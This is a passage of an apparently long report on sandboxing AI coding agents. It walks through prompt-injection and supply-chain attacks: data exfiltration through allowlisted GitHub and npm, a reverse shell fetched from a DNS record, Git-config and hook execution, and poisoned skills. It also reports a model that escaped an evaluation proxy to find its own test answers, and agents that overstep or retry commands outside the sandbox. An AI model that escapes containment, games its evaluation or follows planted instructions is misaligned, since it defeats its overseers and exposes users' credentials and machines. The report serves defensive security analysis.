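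But an allowlist can restrict more than hosts and programs. OpenShell could already restrict requests by type and path, but NVIDIA's early GitHub rules restricted neither. A rule that allowed changes only to the user's own repositories, similar to the one in Claude Code on the web, would have blocked Lasso's pull request regardless of its purpose. The first attack is therefore strong evidence against a broad GitHub rule but much weaker evidence against allowlists in general.

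It is also doubtful that the agent was hijacked when the data was stolen in either attack. The user asked for a project, and OpenClaw installed the code for it. A monitor that examined only the agent's intentions during installation would have found nothing wrong. An ordinary script then stole the data, and it would have done the same if a developer had typed the install command in that sandbox. Pearl told TechTalks that "behaved as configured" is a fair defence when the sandbox contains a deterministic program, but not when it contains an agent whose behaviour depends on the text it reads. That description of an agent fits OpenClaw after the change to SOUL.md better than it fits the script that leaked the data.

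Lasso reported the attacks to NVIDIA before publishing. NVIDIA replied that the attacks fell outside the scope of its disclosure programme, because NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the impact of prompt injection in such situations. Pearl answers that the sandbox did not limit the impact of these attacks, since a permitted program sent the data out.

The disagreement depends partly on which impact one considers. The container kept the scripts away from the host. Pearl acknowledged in the TechTalks interview that without this layer, an attacker on a developer's machine could usually reach SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser cookies. But inside the container, the scripts could read and send whatever OpenClaw could, and the sandbox did not reduce that loss.

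The two companies hardly differ on the mechanism. In its guidance, NVIDIA calls each allowed endpoint "a potential data exfiltration path" and warns that an agent can send credentials or conversation history to any host it can reach. The companies disagree about who should deal with the risk. NVIDIA tells users to add only the destinations a task requires, while Pearl wants vendors to say explicitly that a sandbox cannot protect users from a broad class of attacks on the agent inside it.

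### How the defaults changed afterwards

NVIDIA has since closed both routes that Lasso used, at least by default. By late April 2026, the online version of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* no longer included GitHub or Telegram in the baseline, and users who needed GitHub had to add it during setup. NVIDIA gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether Lasso's report prompted it.

A later version of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* introduced three levels of access. "Restricted" adds nothing to the baseline. "Balanced", the default, adds npm, PyPI, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the package manager Homebrew and a search service. "Open" adds Discord, Telegram and other messaging and office services. None includes the separate GitHub rules.

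These changes partly support Pearl's claim that attackers can swap one route for another. The npm rules in "Balanced" used to allow only downloads, which blocked publishing. To fix a compatibility problem with Node.js 22, NVIDIA now passes npm traffic through without inspecting it. NVIDIA says OpenShell still checks the host, port and program, but not the type of request or its contents. An attacker can get an npm account as easily as a GitHub account, and nothing in the documented rule would stop a script from publishing stolen data as a package under that account, although neither NVIDIA nor Lasso reports testing this.

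The Homebrew rules also still allow access to GitHub, although since version 0.0.130 the default level has restricted one GitHub address, which serves raw files, to downloads for the programs Homebrew uses. PyPI, by contrast, remains read-only with publishing blocked. The difference between PyPI and npm suggests that a registry does not have to be an open route out. NVIDIA's npm rule was narrow until a compatibility problem led the company to widen it.

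The default also depends on which agent a user installs. NemoClaw now supports several. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a separate baseline for LangChain's coding agent, Deep Agents Code, and that baseline does include GitHub and package sites.

By autumn 2026, NVIDIA had added a fourth level called "Personal". According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, this level lets every program in the sandbox connect to almost any public or private address on the two ports web traffic normally uses. OpenShell does not ask for approval or inspect what the programs send. NVIDIA says to use this level only with trusted prompts and data, a condition that an agent installing unfamiliar packages cannot meet. At this level, an attacker does not need to find a permitted program or a service that accepts uploads.

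Another change reduces what an attacker can steal. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* state that, since version 0.0.133, new setups using OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and certain other model providers keep the provider's key on the host. Since version 0.0.135, when a user switches between these providers, OpenClaw's configuration file stores a reference to the key instead of the key itself. A script that copied the file would then get a reference that is useless outside the sandbox. Existing sandboxes can remain on the older arrangement, and the change doesn't protect source code, command history or passwords that users keep in ordinary files. Still, it removes much of the configuration file's value to an attacker, without requiring anyone to judge what the agent intended.

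npm 12, which NVIDIA does not control, requires approval for install scripts. This should stop the package in Lasso's second attack from starting its script during installation. The first attack is harder to stop this way because the attacker wrote the whole repository, including the script, and could also include the approval.

### Judging purpose at the boundary

TechTalks reports that Pearl proposes having a model review an agent's actions only when data is about to leave the sandbox. Users can undo local changes by restoring a snapshot, but they cannot recall data once it has left, so Pearl would accept a delay only at that point.

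The check has two layers. The first tracks the sensitive files the agent has read during the session and blocks any request that would send data from them to an unrecognised server, without consulting a model. If this layer cannot decide, a second model checks whether the outgoing data fits the user's original request. The second model receives nothing else the agent has read, which presumably makes it harder to mislead, although the attacker still controls the data it examines.

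Neither Pearl's post nor the interview reports a test of this design, which resembles the kind of product that Lasso sells. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about the design, but it casts little doubt on the attacks, since NVIDIA's early policy confirms the access that the first one relied on.

The first layer might well fail against Lasso's own pull request. The data was going to GitHub, which a developer's system would recognise, so the check would have to tell one repository from another. It would also have to track files opened by every program in the sandbox, because the install script, not the agent, read the configuration file.

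The second model would have a better chance, because building a price tracker plainly does not require sending out a file full of API keys. But the model can compare only what it can read. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, which OpenShell does not do under its current npm rules, and an attacker can encrypt the data before sending it. The system could refuse anything unreadable, but that would block some legitimate uploads. The recurring job may also run when the user has asked for nothing, leaving no current request to compare the data with.

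## The view that containment works when it is switched on and narrow

Lasso's attacks depended on destinations that OpenShell's policy allowed. Much real malware does not limit itself to allowed destinations. The Jscrambler release, for example, contacted destinations that no sensible allowlist would include. NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker, which all build sandboxes, accept that data can leak through a permitted site. They argue that a sandbox still stops many attacks that other defences miss, provided it is switched on and allows little.

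### Enforcement by the operating system

A harness can check only the text of a command before running it. If the command starts a script, the script can launch other programs without the harness detecting them. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, gives this as the reason to enforce limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. Attackers often get around a list of approved commands by using an approved tool to call a restricted one. Coding agents add to the problem because they increasingly write and run short throwaway scripts.

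These limits also hold when a prompt has led the model to do harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's other defences check for actions that depart from the user's wishes, but here the user had entered the request. The company concludes that only file and network limits could have stopped the theft.

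Anthropic does not report repeating the exercise with the sandbox on, and the default settings would have given only partial protection. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files unless the user has hidden them, so only the network rule could have protected them. In manual mode, the harness would have asked the employee who had just pasted the prompt whether to allow the unfamiliar address. Refusing unlisted addresses outright is safer in this case than asking.

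Training makes models harder to fool. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When they had 100 attempts and could adjust their approach as they went, they succeeded about 5 to 6% of the time. An attacker who publishes a repository gets a new attempt with every agent that opens it.

### Mozilla's demonstration

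Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) work for 0DIN, which Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* identifies as Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network. Their *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* describes an attack that starts when a developer copies a repository and asks Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code reads the setup notes, installs the listed dependencies and tries to use the program. The program stops with an error message that the user must first run an initialisation command. Many legitimate programs do this, so Claude Code runs the command and continues.

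The initialisation command started a shell script, which looked up a DNS record on a domain the attacker controlled. DNS records usually hold addresses, but some types can hold arbitrary text, and this one held an encoded command. The script ran it and opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server that let the attacker type commands as the developer. The developer saw only two lines of output, one when setup began and one when the environment was ready.

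The attacker could now read any passwords and access tokens in the developer's environment variables and could install a backdoor. The attacker could also change what the next victim's machine would run by editing the DNS record, without modifying the repository.

The repository did not contain the final command, but it did contain the script that fetched text from a stranger's domain and ran it. A scanner could look for that pattern, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would catch it. Their point about the agent is stronger. Claude Code evaluated a documented command that fixed a known error, and the harmful step came several programs later. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including whatever its scripts fetch. This would help, but the attacker could change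 the fetched text between the check and the run.

### Which steps a sandbox would have blocked

Hall and Engelbrecht do not say whether Claude Code's sandbox was on, or how many times they ran the attack. The sandbox is off by default, so a user who kept the default settings would not have had its protection. The analysis below is based on the products' documented rules, not on a test.

Under a default-deny sandbox, Claude Code could still have read the setup notes and, once the user had allowed the registry, installed the dependencies. The initialisation command would also have started, but the shell script would have inherited the sandbox's limits.

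The DNS lookup is the first step that should have failed. 0DIN's script sent its query straight to a public DNS server, but Anthropic says sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox. Codex gives commands no network access by default. In both products, the script should therefore have received nothing to run. If the lookup returns no text, the script skips the hidden command and still prints its success message, so the developer might never have learned of the attempt.

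The reverse shell needed a second connection, to the attacker's own server. A list of approved destinations would have blocked that connection even if the lookup had worked. NVIDIA says more generally that blocking connections to arbitrary sites prevents a remote shell unless the attacker has another exploit. File rules would also have blocked most ways of getting back in later.

The sandbox would have done much less to hide the developer's secrets. The default file rules would have let a malicious script collect credentials, but the script could have sent them only to permitted sites. An attacker who used such a site, as Lasso did, might still have got them out.

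NVIDIA recommends restricting DNS lookups to trusted servers, which would have blocked 0DIN's query because the query specified its own server. But a trusted server will normally look up an attacker's domain like any other. To block this route, the sandbox also has to refuse lookups of unlisted names, as Docker's does.

All of this assumes the command stayed inside the sandbox. Claude Code can retry a failed command without restrictions unless the user has turned on strict mode, and 0DIN's attack exploits the agent's tendency to work around errors. A Codex user who had switched on network access without the separate proxy would have had no rules limiting destinations, so both the lookup and the reverse shell could have gone through.

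### How much network access to allow

Supporters of sandboxing disagree about whether an agent should have any outside connection while it works. The moderate view is that it may reach a short list of chosen destinations. OpenAI (2026) describes taking this approach to its own staff's use of Codex. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for the rest. The sample configuration approves only Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own domains in advance, far fewer than the 71 domains in the "Common dependencies" preset for Codex cloud. Administrators also prevent employees from choosing the mode that removes the sandbox. Some commands still run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that only view pull requests on GitHub.

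University of Cambridge guidance on Docker Sandboxes similarly recommends denying by default, "then widen deliberately", but suggests starting with Docker's "Balanced" policy. A team that follows this advice starts with a list Docker has already widened and has to remove entries to narrow it.

The strict view is that the agent should have no outbound route. *Agent Sandboxing*, by OpenHands, a company that sells a platform for coding agents, rejects even a connection through a proxy. It proposes a private registry inside the organisation that holds copies of only the packages the agent needs, local imitations of outside services, and a firewall that drops all traffic to unapproved addresses. OpenHands acknowledges that keeping the copies and imitations up to date is ongoing work for the organisation.

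OpenHands bases its case on an incident in July 2026. By its account, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skills in an environment whose only link to the outside was a proxy for installing packages. The model found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's evaluation systems to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face. It was apparently looking for the answers to its own test. OpenHands was not involved and has a product to sell. The attacker was also a model instructed to find and exploit flaws, which is far more capable than an ordinary install script. Still, the incident shows that a proxy used to restrict destinations is itself a program an attacker can break into.

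OpenHands says that if someone compromises a private registry, the agent fails but does not escape. That is true only if the registry's machine cannot reach the internet either, and a machine that downloads updates from npm or PyPI can. The organisation would need to copy packages in by a separate route, or restrict the registry's connections as tightly as the agent's.

The strict view also depends on when the project's own scripts run. Before its relaunch, Codex cloud came close to the strict design, but only after setup. 0DIN's repository presented its initialisation command as a first-time setup step, so a user might reasonably have put it in the setup script. The attacker could then have had a shell in the container before the offline phase began. Supplying packages beforehand protects the user only if that preparation runs with few secrets and narrow network access.

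### Sandboxes that are off or too wide

A sandbox only protects users who leave it on, and users who find one obstructive tend to loosen it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that some Codex users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox, while others write rules that let whole families of commands run outside it. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any code. One user's rules always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

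Direct figures on sandbox use are scarce. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that a third of requests on supported platforms in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran in the sandbox in February 2026. Cursor had introduced the feature over the previous three months, so the share may have grown since. Heavy users also have more weight in this figure because it is a share of requests rather than people.

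The available numbers for Claude Code concern approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules approved any Python or Node.js command, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything.

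The security company UpGuard (2026) found a similar pattern in 18,470 Claude Code settings files on GitHub. It concluded that one in five developers had given AI coding tools unrestricted access to take high-risk actions without oversight. Developers who publish their personal settings may be less careful than most, so the true share could be lower.

These approval figures do not measure how many people are exposed. A developer who skips every prompt inside a locked-down virtual machine may be safer than one who reads each prompt with no sandbox. Docker applies this principle in its product, which starts agents with their permission prompts off, and tells users that "the sandbox is the safety, not the prompt". Skipping prompts without a sandbox is the worrying combination, and the published figures do not show how common it is.

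### Trading prompts for a boundary

Vendors answer that a sandbox can save users work. If it already blocks dangerous actions, the harness doesn't need to interrupt users as often, and they have less reason to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Zed, which makes a code editor, has gone further by turning its sandbox on by default. Zed's agent cannot write outside the project or use the network unless the user grants a temporary exception, and the agent must give a reason when it requests one. It can never request write access to Git's own folder, where it could plant a program that would later run outside the sandbox.

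OpenAI illustrates the reduction in approval requests with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by its internal agents. According to Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In the new Auto-review mode, a second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. The ratio will vary with the work and the settings, but it suggests that a coding agent can do most of its work inside a fairly tight sandbox.

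The 713 approved actions are a weaker point, because each ran outside the sandbox after a reviewer model judged it safe, and the case for containment rests on the fact that models make mistakes. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped without being attacked. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it. 0DIN's initialisation command would be hard for such a reviewer to catch, because it looks routine and only the script it runs is suspicious.

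Claude Code's auto mode reduces permission prompts without requiring a sandbox. Its classifier missed about 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. A user whose plan defaults to auto mode and who never turns the sandbox on relies on the classifier alone.

### Leaks through approved sites

Anthropic concedes the central point of Lasso's argument, citing its own product. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine and has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic through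 because it was going to an approved address.

Anthropic says it used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations and now thinks of it as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there. The company added a second proxy that inspects traffic to its own service and accepts only the token issued to that virtual machine. Lasso's script would fail a similar check because it carried the attacker's own GitHub token. The check was easier for Anthropic because it issues the tokens itself. For a site that someone else runs, the proxy would first have to know which accounts belong to the user.

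Docker's default list also contains broad entries, and Docker advises users to review the list and remove what they don't use. Under the strict view, users remove all outside destinations, which avoids most of this work. But an agent whose harness runs inside the sandbox still has to reach its model, so at least one outside service has to stay open unless the organisation runs the model itself.

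## The view that the danger lies in what the sandbox leaves out

A sandbox with no network connection still shares the project folder with the host. Sandboxed commands can change files there, and programs outside the sandbox, such as the user's editor, Git and the harness, read those files and sometimes run what they find. A hostile repository or package can therefore get code to run on the host without sending any traffic or breaking any of the sandbox's rules. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series by the security company Pillar, argues that an agent's reach includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". Files the agent never wrote can pose the same problem, because a repository can arrive with dangerous settings already in it.

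### Code that runs when a project opens

Claude Code and Codex ask users whether they trust a project before loading all of its settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what a hostile project can run after the user says yes but before they type anything.

Since version 0.129.0, Codex has guarded the most obvious route by skipping a project's hooks until the user reviews each hook's exact definition. But a project can also define MCP servers, and a local MCP server is a program that Codex starts on the user's machine. Datadog's test project named one of its own scripts as a server. Codex started the script as soon as the trusted project opened, with no model response or command approval required.

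Datadog used a Claude Code project setting to change PATH, the list of folders where the system looks for programs. Claude Code normally runs Git at startup to learn about the repository, but the test project had put one of its own folders first on the list, so Claude Code ran the project's imitation of Git instead. The imitation then called the real Git, so the session continued normally. Other environment variables can affect other programs in similar ways, and Datadog argues that no list of forbidden variables would be complete.

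Attackers already use such methods. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to trust malicious projects, and the VS Code editor then ran tasks from them. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever the user reopened the project.

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether it is a security flaw for a repository to run code after the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a cloned repository that could run unsandboxed code in Claude Code after one keypress. Anthropic declined the report because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to its entire configuration. This view gives the prompt a clear meaning, but few users could know what they are consenting to. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects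 in a disposable environment without credentials.

On a build server, there may be nobody to ask for approval, and Adversa AI says its attack needed no keypress there. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, automatically trusted the project folder when it ran without an interactive terminal. A settings file in the repository could then approve shell commands in advance. Google confirmed the flaw, and Gemini CLI now strips such permissions.

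#### Git's own settings

In September 2026, the security company Manifold disclosed GitSpawn, a group of flaws that in some products let an attacker's code run before the user answered the trust prompt. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven agents, four of them unpatched at publication.

*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack that uses a Git performance setting, which names a program for finding changed files. Git reads this setting from the repository's configuration and runs the program during routine operations such as a status check. Coding agents perform these checks at startup, outside the sandbox, so an attacker who controls the configuration can choose a program for the host to run. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program ran before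 the user accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in. OpenAI published three advisories for the same kind of flaw in Codex.

The attack is limited because cloning a repository does not copy its local Git configuration, so an agent that clones a project from GitHub does not receive the hostile setting. Manifold, quoted in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, says the files have to arrive with the configuration already inside, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive. Attackers can sometimes get around this by hiding a second repository in a subfolder of the first, because a clone copies the subfolder too. GitHub has published an advisory for an attack of this kind on Copilot CLI.

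*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that VS Code had already closed the same flaw in 2021. Another company found it in Claude Code in April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it. But it came back in June, and a second route was still open when Manifold published. Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated earlier ones.

Manifold recommends that agents override the dangerous setting every time they call Git in the background. grith, which sells a security proxy for agents, tested this on one version of Git and found that the override blocked the attack, but a protection Git introduced in 2022 did not.

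Overriding one setting may leave others open to attack. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a coding tool that had disabled several of Git's ways of running a program but not filters, which transform a file's contents before Git compares them. A repository can give its filters any name, so a developer cannot block them all with a fixed list. GitLab says agent makers tend to block only the route used in their last incident. It recommends overriding every relevant setting or avoiding Git's filters altogether.

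Cursor had two related flaws that attackers could exploit without a hostile Git configuration. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Cursor could run a program named git from the project folder, and that this flaw was still unpatched seven months after the security company Mindgard reported it.

The other flaw was in a feature that gives the agent a separate copy of the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* explains that the feature read setup commands from an ordinary project file and ran them before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. Within three days, Cursor changed the feature so that the commands ran only after the trust prompt. It then closed Manifold's report as having no security impact, partly because a user would first have to clone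 or open the attacker's repository. Manifold answered that the product is meant for cloning repositories, and said in August that the commands still ran outside the sandbox.

### Files written inside and run outside

An attack can also start inside the sandbox. Python developers often keep a project's interpreter and packages in a folder called a virtual environment. Pillar found that Cursor's sandboxed agent could replace the interpreter in that folder. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then executed the replacement while looking for available interpreters. Pillar assumed that planted instructions had misled the agent, but an install script in the same sandbox could presumably have changed the same file.

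Pillar published seven findings in July 2026.

| Product | What the sandboxed agent used | What acted on it outside | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The interpreter in a virtual environment | Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder with an unusual name | Git integration | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Cursor's hook system | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
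| Codex CLI | A "safe" Git command that could overwrite Git's settings | A later Git command | Fixed in version 0.95.0; bounty paid |
| Antigravity, Google's code editor | An editor task file | The editor's task runner | Severity downgraded |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A connection to Docker on the host | Docker | Fixed |
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox did not block | macOS | Severity downgraded |

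The first five findings support Pillar's argument most directly, because each depends on a file the agent could write and another program later used. The last two are closer to ordinary sandbox failures. In one, the sandboxes let the agent use Docker, which can start containers with access to the host's files. In the other, Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything its rules did not specifically forbid, and those rules were incomplete.

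Several of the fixes depend on knowing which files are dangerous, which is hard. Cohen (2026) explains in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4* that Cursor protected the usual location of Git's configuration but not the other places where Git can keep it. Git recognises a repository by its contents, so the agent could create one under another name.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a poisoned repository. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw, and Pillar replied that trusting such a repository is an everyday risk with these tools. Pillar's argument is stronger than Google's when agents regularly set up strangers' projects. A developer who opens only their company's own code faces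 a smaller risk, though a hostile dependency could still plant the file.

#### The agent's own configuration

In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, a study that the security company Cymulate published in April 2026, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found that sandboxed code or tools in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could change files that control the agents themselves. The changes took effect outside the sandbox the next time the agent started.

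Claude Code's Linux sandbox made the project's settings file read-only only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects did not have one, so malicious code could create the file and add a hook that would run with the user's full access in the next session. Anthropic fixed the flaw 16 days after it was reported.

In Codex, the file-editing tool could create the project's configuration folder without approval if the folder did not exist. The new configuration could turn off the sandbox. It could also leave the sandbox on and name a notification program that Codex would run outside the sandbox after each turn, so a user who checked the sandbox setting would have seen nothing wrong.

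OpenAI closed the report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the configuration file required the user's approval. Cymulate replied that injection was only one way to deliver the attack, and that Codex did not ask for approval when the folder was missing. It says OpenAI never answered this point. Cymulate demonstrated the flaw with direct prompts, which showed that the tool could write the file but not how often a hostile repository would get a model to do so. Codex now stops sandboxed commands from changing certain project configuration files, but that rule may not cover the file-editing tool, which Cymulate's attack used.

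Gemini CLI ran the agent in a container that could write to the user's main configuration folder. Changes to that folder affected every project the user later opened, and the folder also held the user's Google login token. A separate flaw on Windows let a project supply a fake copy of a program that Gemini CLI needed to start the container, so the attacker's code ran before the sandbox existed. Cymulate reported these problems in January, and Google had not fixed them when the study appeared in April.

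### Package settings that outlast the session

Package managers read settings files that specify which registry to use. An attacker who changes that setting to their own server does not need to run code on the host during the session, because the next installation, perhaps weeks later, will download packages from that server.

Qu and colleagues tested this as part of a larger experiment on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. They hid malicious code in the examples and configuration templates of 1,070 skills, then asked agents to use them for ordinary tasks. In Codex's automatic mode, the agent wrote three harmful files without breaking a sandbox rule. Two were pip settings files that pointed to other package sources, and one was an npm settings file containing an access token. The sandbox allowed the changes because developers legitimately create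 such files in their projects.

The npm file is the clearer danger, since npm reads settings from the project folder. pip normally ignores a settings file there unless it is in the active virtual environment or an environment variable points to it. Qu and colleagues say the files would affect later installations but do not report running one. They confirmed the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme and do not mention a fix for Codex.

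Models seem to have particular trouble recognising this kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, carried out 2.3% of all the malicious examples but 6.3% of those that tampered with configuration. The only example that succeeded with all three models tested in Claude Code was a nine-line script that added a package source to pip's settings. The models treated it as routine setup. The models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

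#### Risky settings without an attacker

Some projects have risky settings even though nobody has attacked them. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 scan of the agent configuration in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 were working setups and the rest were collections of skills. Among the 1,063 setups with MCP servers, 24.5% included at least one server package without specifying its version.

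If a package's version is not pinned, the package runner may download the newest release. If an attacker takes over the package, the malicious release can run on the developer's machine without any change to the repository. MCP servers usually run outside the sandbox, so an unpinned server is more dangerous than an unpinned dependency that the agent installs inside it. Pinning the version helps, but the package's own dependencies can still change unless a lockfile pins them too.

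The scan also found settings that approve very broad groups of commands or tools in advance. In total, 15.4% of all setups had at least one of the three problems, counting these settings and the unpinned servers. Kapner and colleagues looked for repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools, so their figures may not apply to ordinary projects. They examined what the files declared but did not test what happened when an agent loaded them.

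### Protecting configuration files

Vendors can make the most dangerous files read-only inside the sandbox. Anthropic now does this for Claude Code's settings, hooks and MCP configuration, for shell startup files, for the settings folders of two common editors, and for Git's hooks and configuration. On Linux, Claude Code also creates temporary read-only placeholders for protected files that do not yet exist, which closes the gap Cymulate found. Users cannot exempt individual files from this protection without turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

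The list would block several of the attacks that Pillar found in other products, but it does not include virtual environments or package managers' settings, so sandboxed code could still replace a Python interpreter or redirect npm. Some of the protection applies only to the main project folder, not to its subfolders. The rules block only changes, so they do not protect against a hostile file that was already in the repository.

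Ignoring a repository's settings is a better defence against files that arrive with the project. Claude Code never lets a project turn off file restrictions or decide where the proxy may send a masked credential. It blocks the other project settings that loosen the sandbox only if the sandbox is compulsory. An individual user can make it compulsory by starting Claude Code with a command-line option that disables unsandboxed retries, but disabling them in the user's ordinary settings file is not enough.

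These rules would probably not have stopped Datadog's attack on Claude Code. That attack changed where the harness looked for Git, and the harness ran Git outside the sandbox.

### Checking the file instead of its name

Many of these flaws arise because a program checks a name and then acts on whatever that name points to. For example, a project might contain a file called config.txt that is really a link to a file of passwords. A harness that checks only the name will let the agent read the passwords. In one case from 2026, six coding assistants wrote to files outside the project through such links, and their approval prompts showed only the link's name.

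*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) proposes a design that identifies the actual file before deciding whether to allow access. The agent runs in a sandbox where it cannot open project files, start programs or connect to the network by itself. It sends each request to a broker, a separate program that follows any links, applies its rules to the file they lead to, and checks again when it opens the file. Programs that the broker starts run in their own sandbox under the same rules. If a request needs a person's approval, that approval covers only the file the person reviewed and expires after one use.

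Commey tested a macOS prototype against 74 scripted attacks and compared it with simpler defences.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 |
| Allowed tools plus a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| Commey's design | 2, with 14 more held for a person to review |

Eight of the attacks planted a file for a program outside the sandbox to run later. All eight succeeded against the ordinary command sandbox, but Commey's design blocked three and held the other five for review. The only attacks that got through the design were two others that disguised a secret and sent it to an approved destination, which Commey does not claim the design prevents.

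The comparison probably makes current products look weaker than they are. Commey's ordinary sandbox was an imitation that left every project file writable, whereas Claude Code protects some of the files these attacks used. The new design also relies heavily on human approval. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded. The study did not test whether reviewers would make good decisions.

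The prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations and four of seven longer tasks, while the simpler defences completed all of them. It could not create a virtual environment or run a build that starts other programs. The tests did not include installing a package, but the prototype would struggle with an ordinary npm installation because the programs it starts have no network access and cannot start other programs. It is therefore not yet practical for an agent that sets up unfamiliar projects.

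Even this design needs a list of files that other programs might run. Commey's rules detect a Git repository or a virtual environment by its defining features, so they still work if the folder is renamed. But someone has to add a rule for each new tool that runs files in its own way.

### Putting the whole harness in the sandbox

A user can avoid many of these problems by running the entire harness, including its background Git commands, in a container or virtual machine. Datadog's two attacks and GitSpawn would still run, but they could reach only what was inside that container or virtual machine. Commey's tests support this. The ordinary command sandbox stopped the GitSpawn attack because, in that experiment, Git ran inside it.

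A sandbox protects only what the user keeps outside it. If the harness holds the key for its model, malicious code in the sandbox can read it unless credential masking keeps the real key outside. Gemini CLI's container undermined this protection in another way. The agent ran inside it but shared its configuration with the host, and files in the project could manipulate the program that started the container.

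Sandboxing the harness also leaves the user's other programs outside the sandbox. If the container shares the project folder with the host, an editor on the host can still run a planted task or interpreter. The user could run the editor inside the sandbox too, or keep the files there and transfer finished work through Git. A normal Git transfer omits the local configuration that GitSpawn used but includes any editor tasks and package settings the agent committed, so somebody has to check those files before opening the project or installing its dependencies on the host.

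Some of the risk comes from the code the user asked the agent to write. Commey gives the example of an agent that edits a build file or a test, which the developer later runs. No file rule can separate a harmful edit from a useful one there, so the developer has to review the change.

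## Can a malicious package be stopped before it runs?

A sandbox limits what a package's code can do once it is running. An agent can also stop the package earlier, after the model proposes an install command but before the harness runs it. Security researchers disagree about how it should do this. Some want the agent's own model, a second model or a person to judge each action. Others prefer fixed checks, such as whether a package comes from an approved registry, because a convincing README cannot change the result.

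Bagmar and Saraf tested both approaches in mid-2026. Their experiments cover agents that set up a stranger's project from poisoned instructions, but not the hardest case, in which an attacker takes over a genuine package, so its name and source are both correct.

### Twelve attacks on a setup guide

Bagmar and Saraf built small Python projects with working code and planted one attack in each, usually in the documentation or configuration. They then asked an agent, without mentioning security, to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module loaded.

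The researchers ran twelve scenarios in five classes on nine pairings of model and harness: three Claude models in Claude Code, two of those models in Copilot CLI, three GPT models in Codex CLI, and Cursor with automatic model selection. They ran most scenarios ten times on each pairing. For four of the wrong-name scenarios and for the vulnerable versions, they used ten different packages and tested each one three times.

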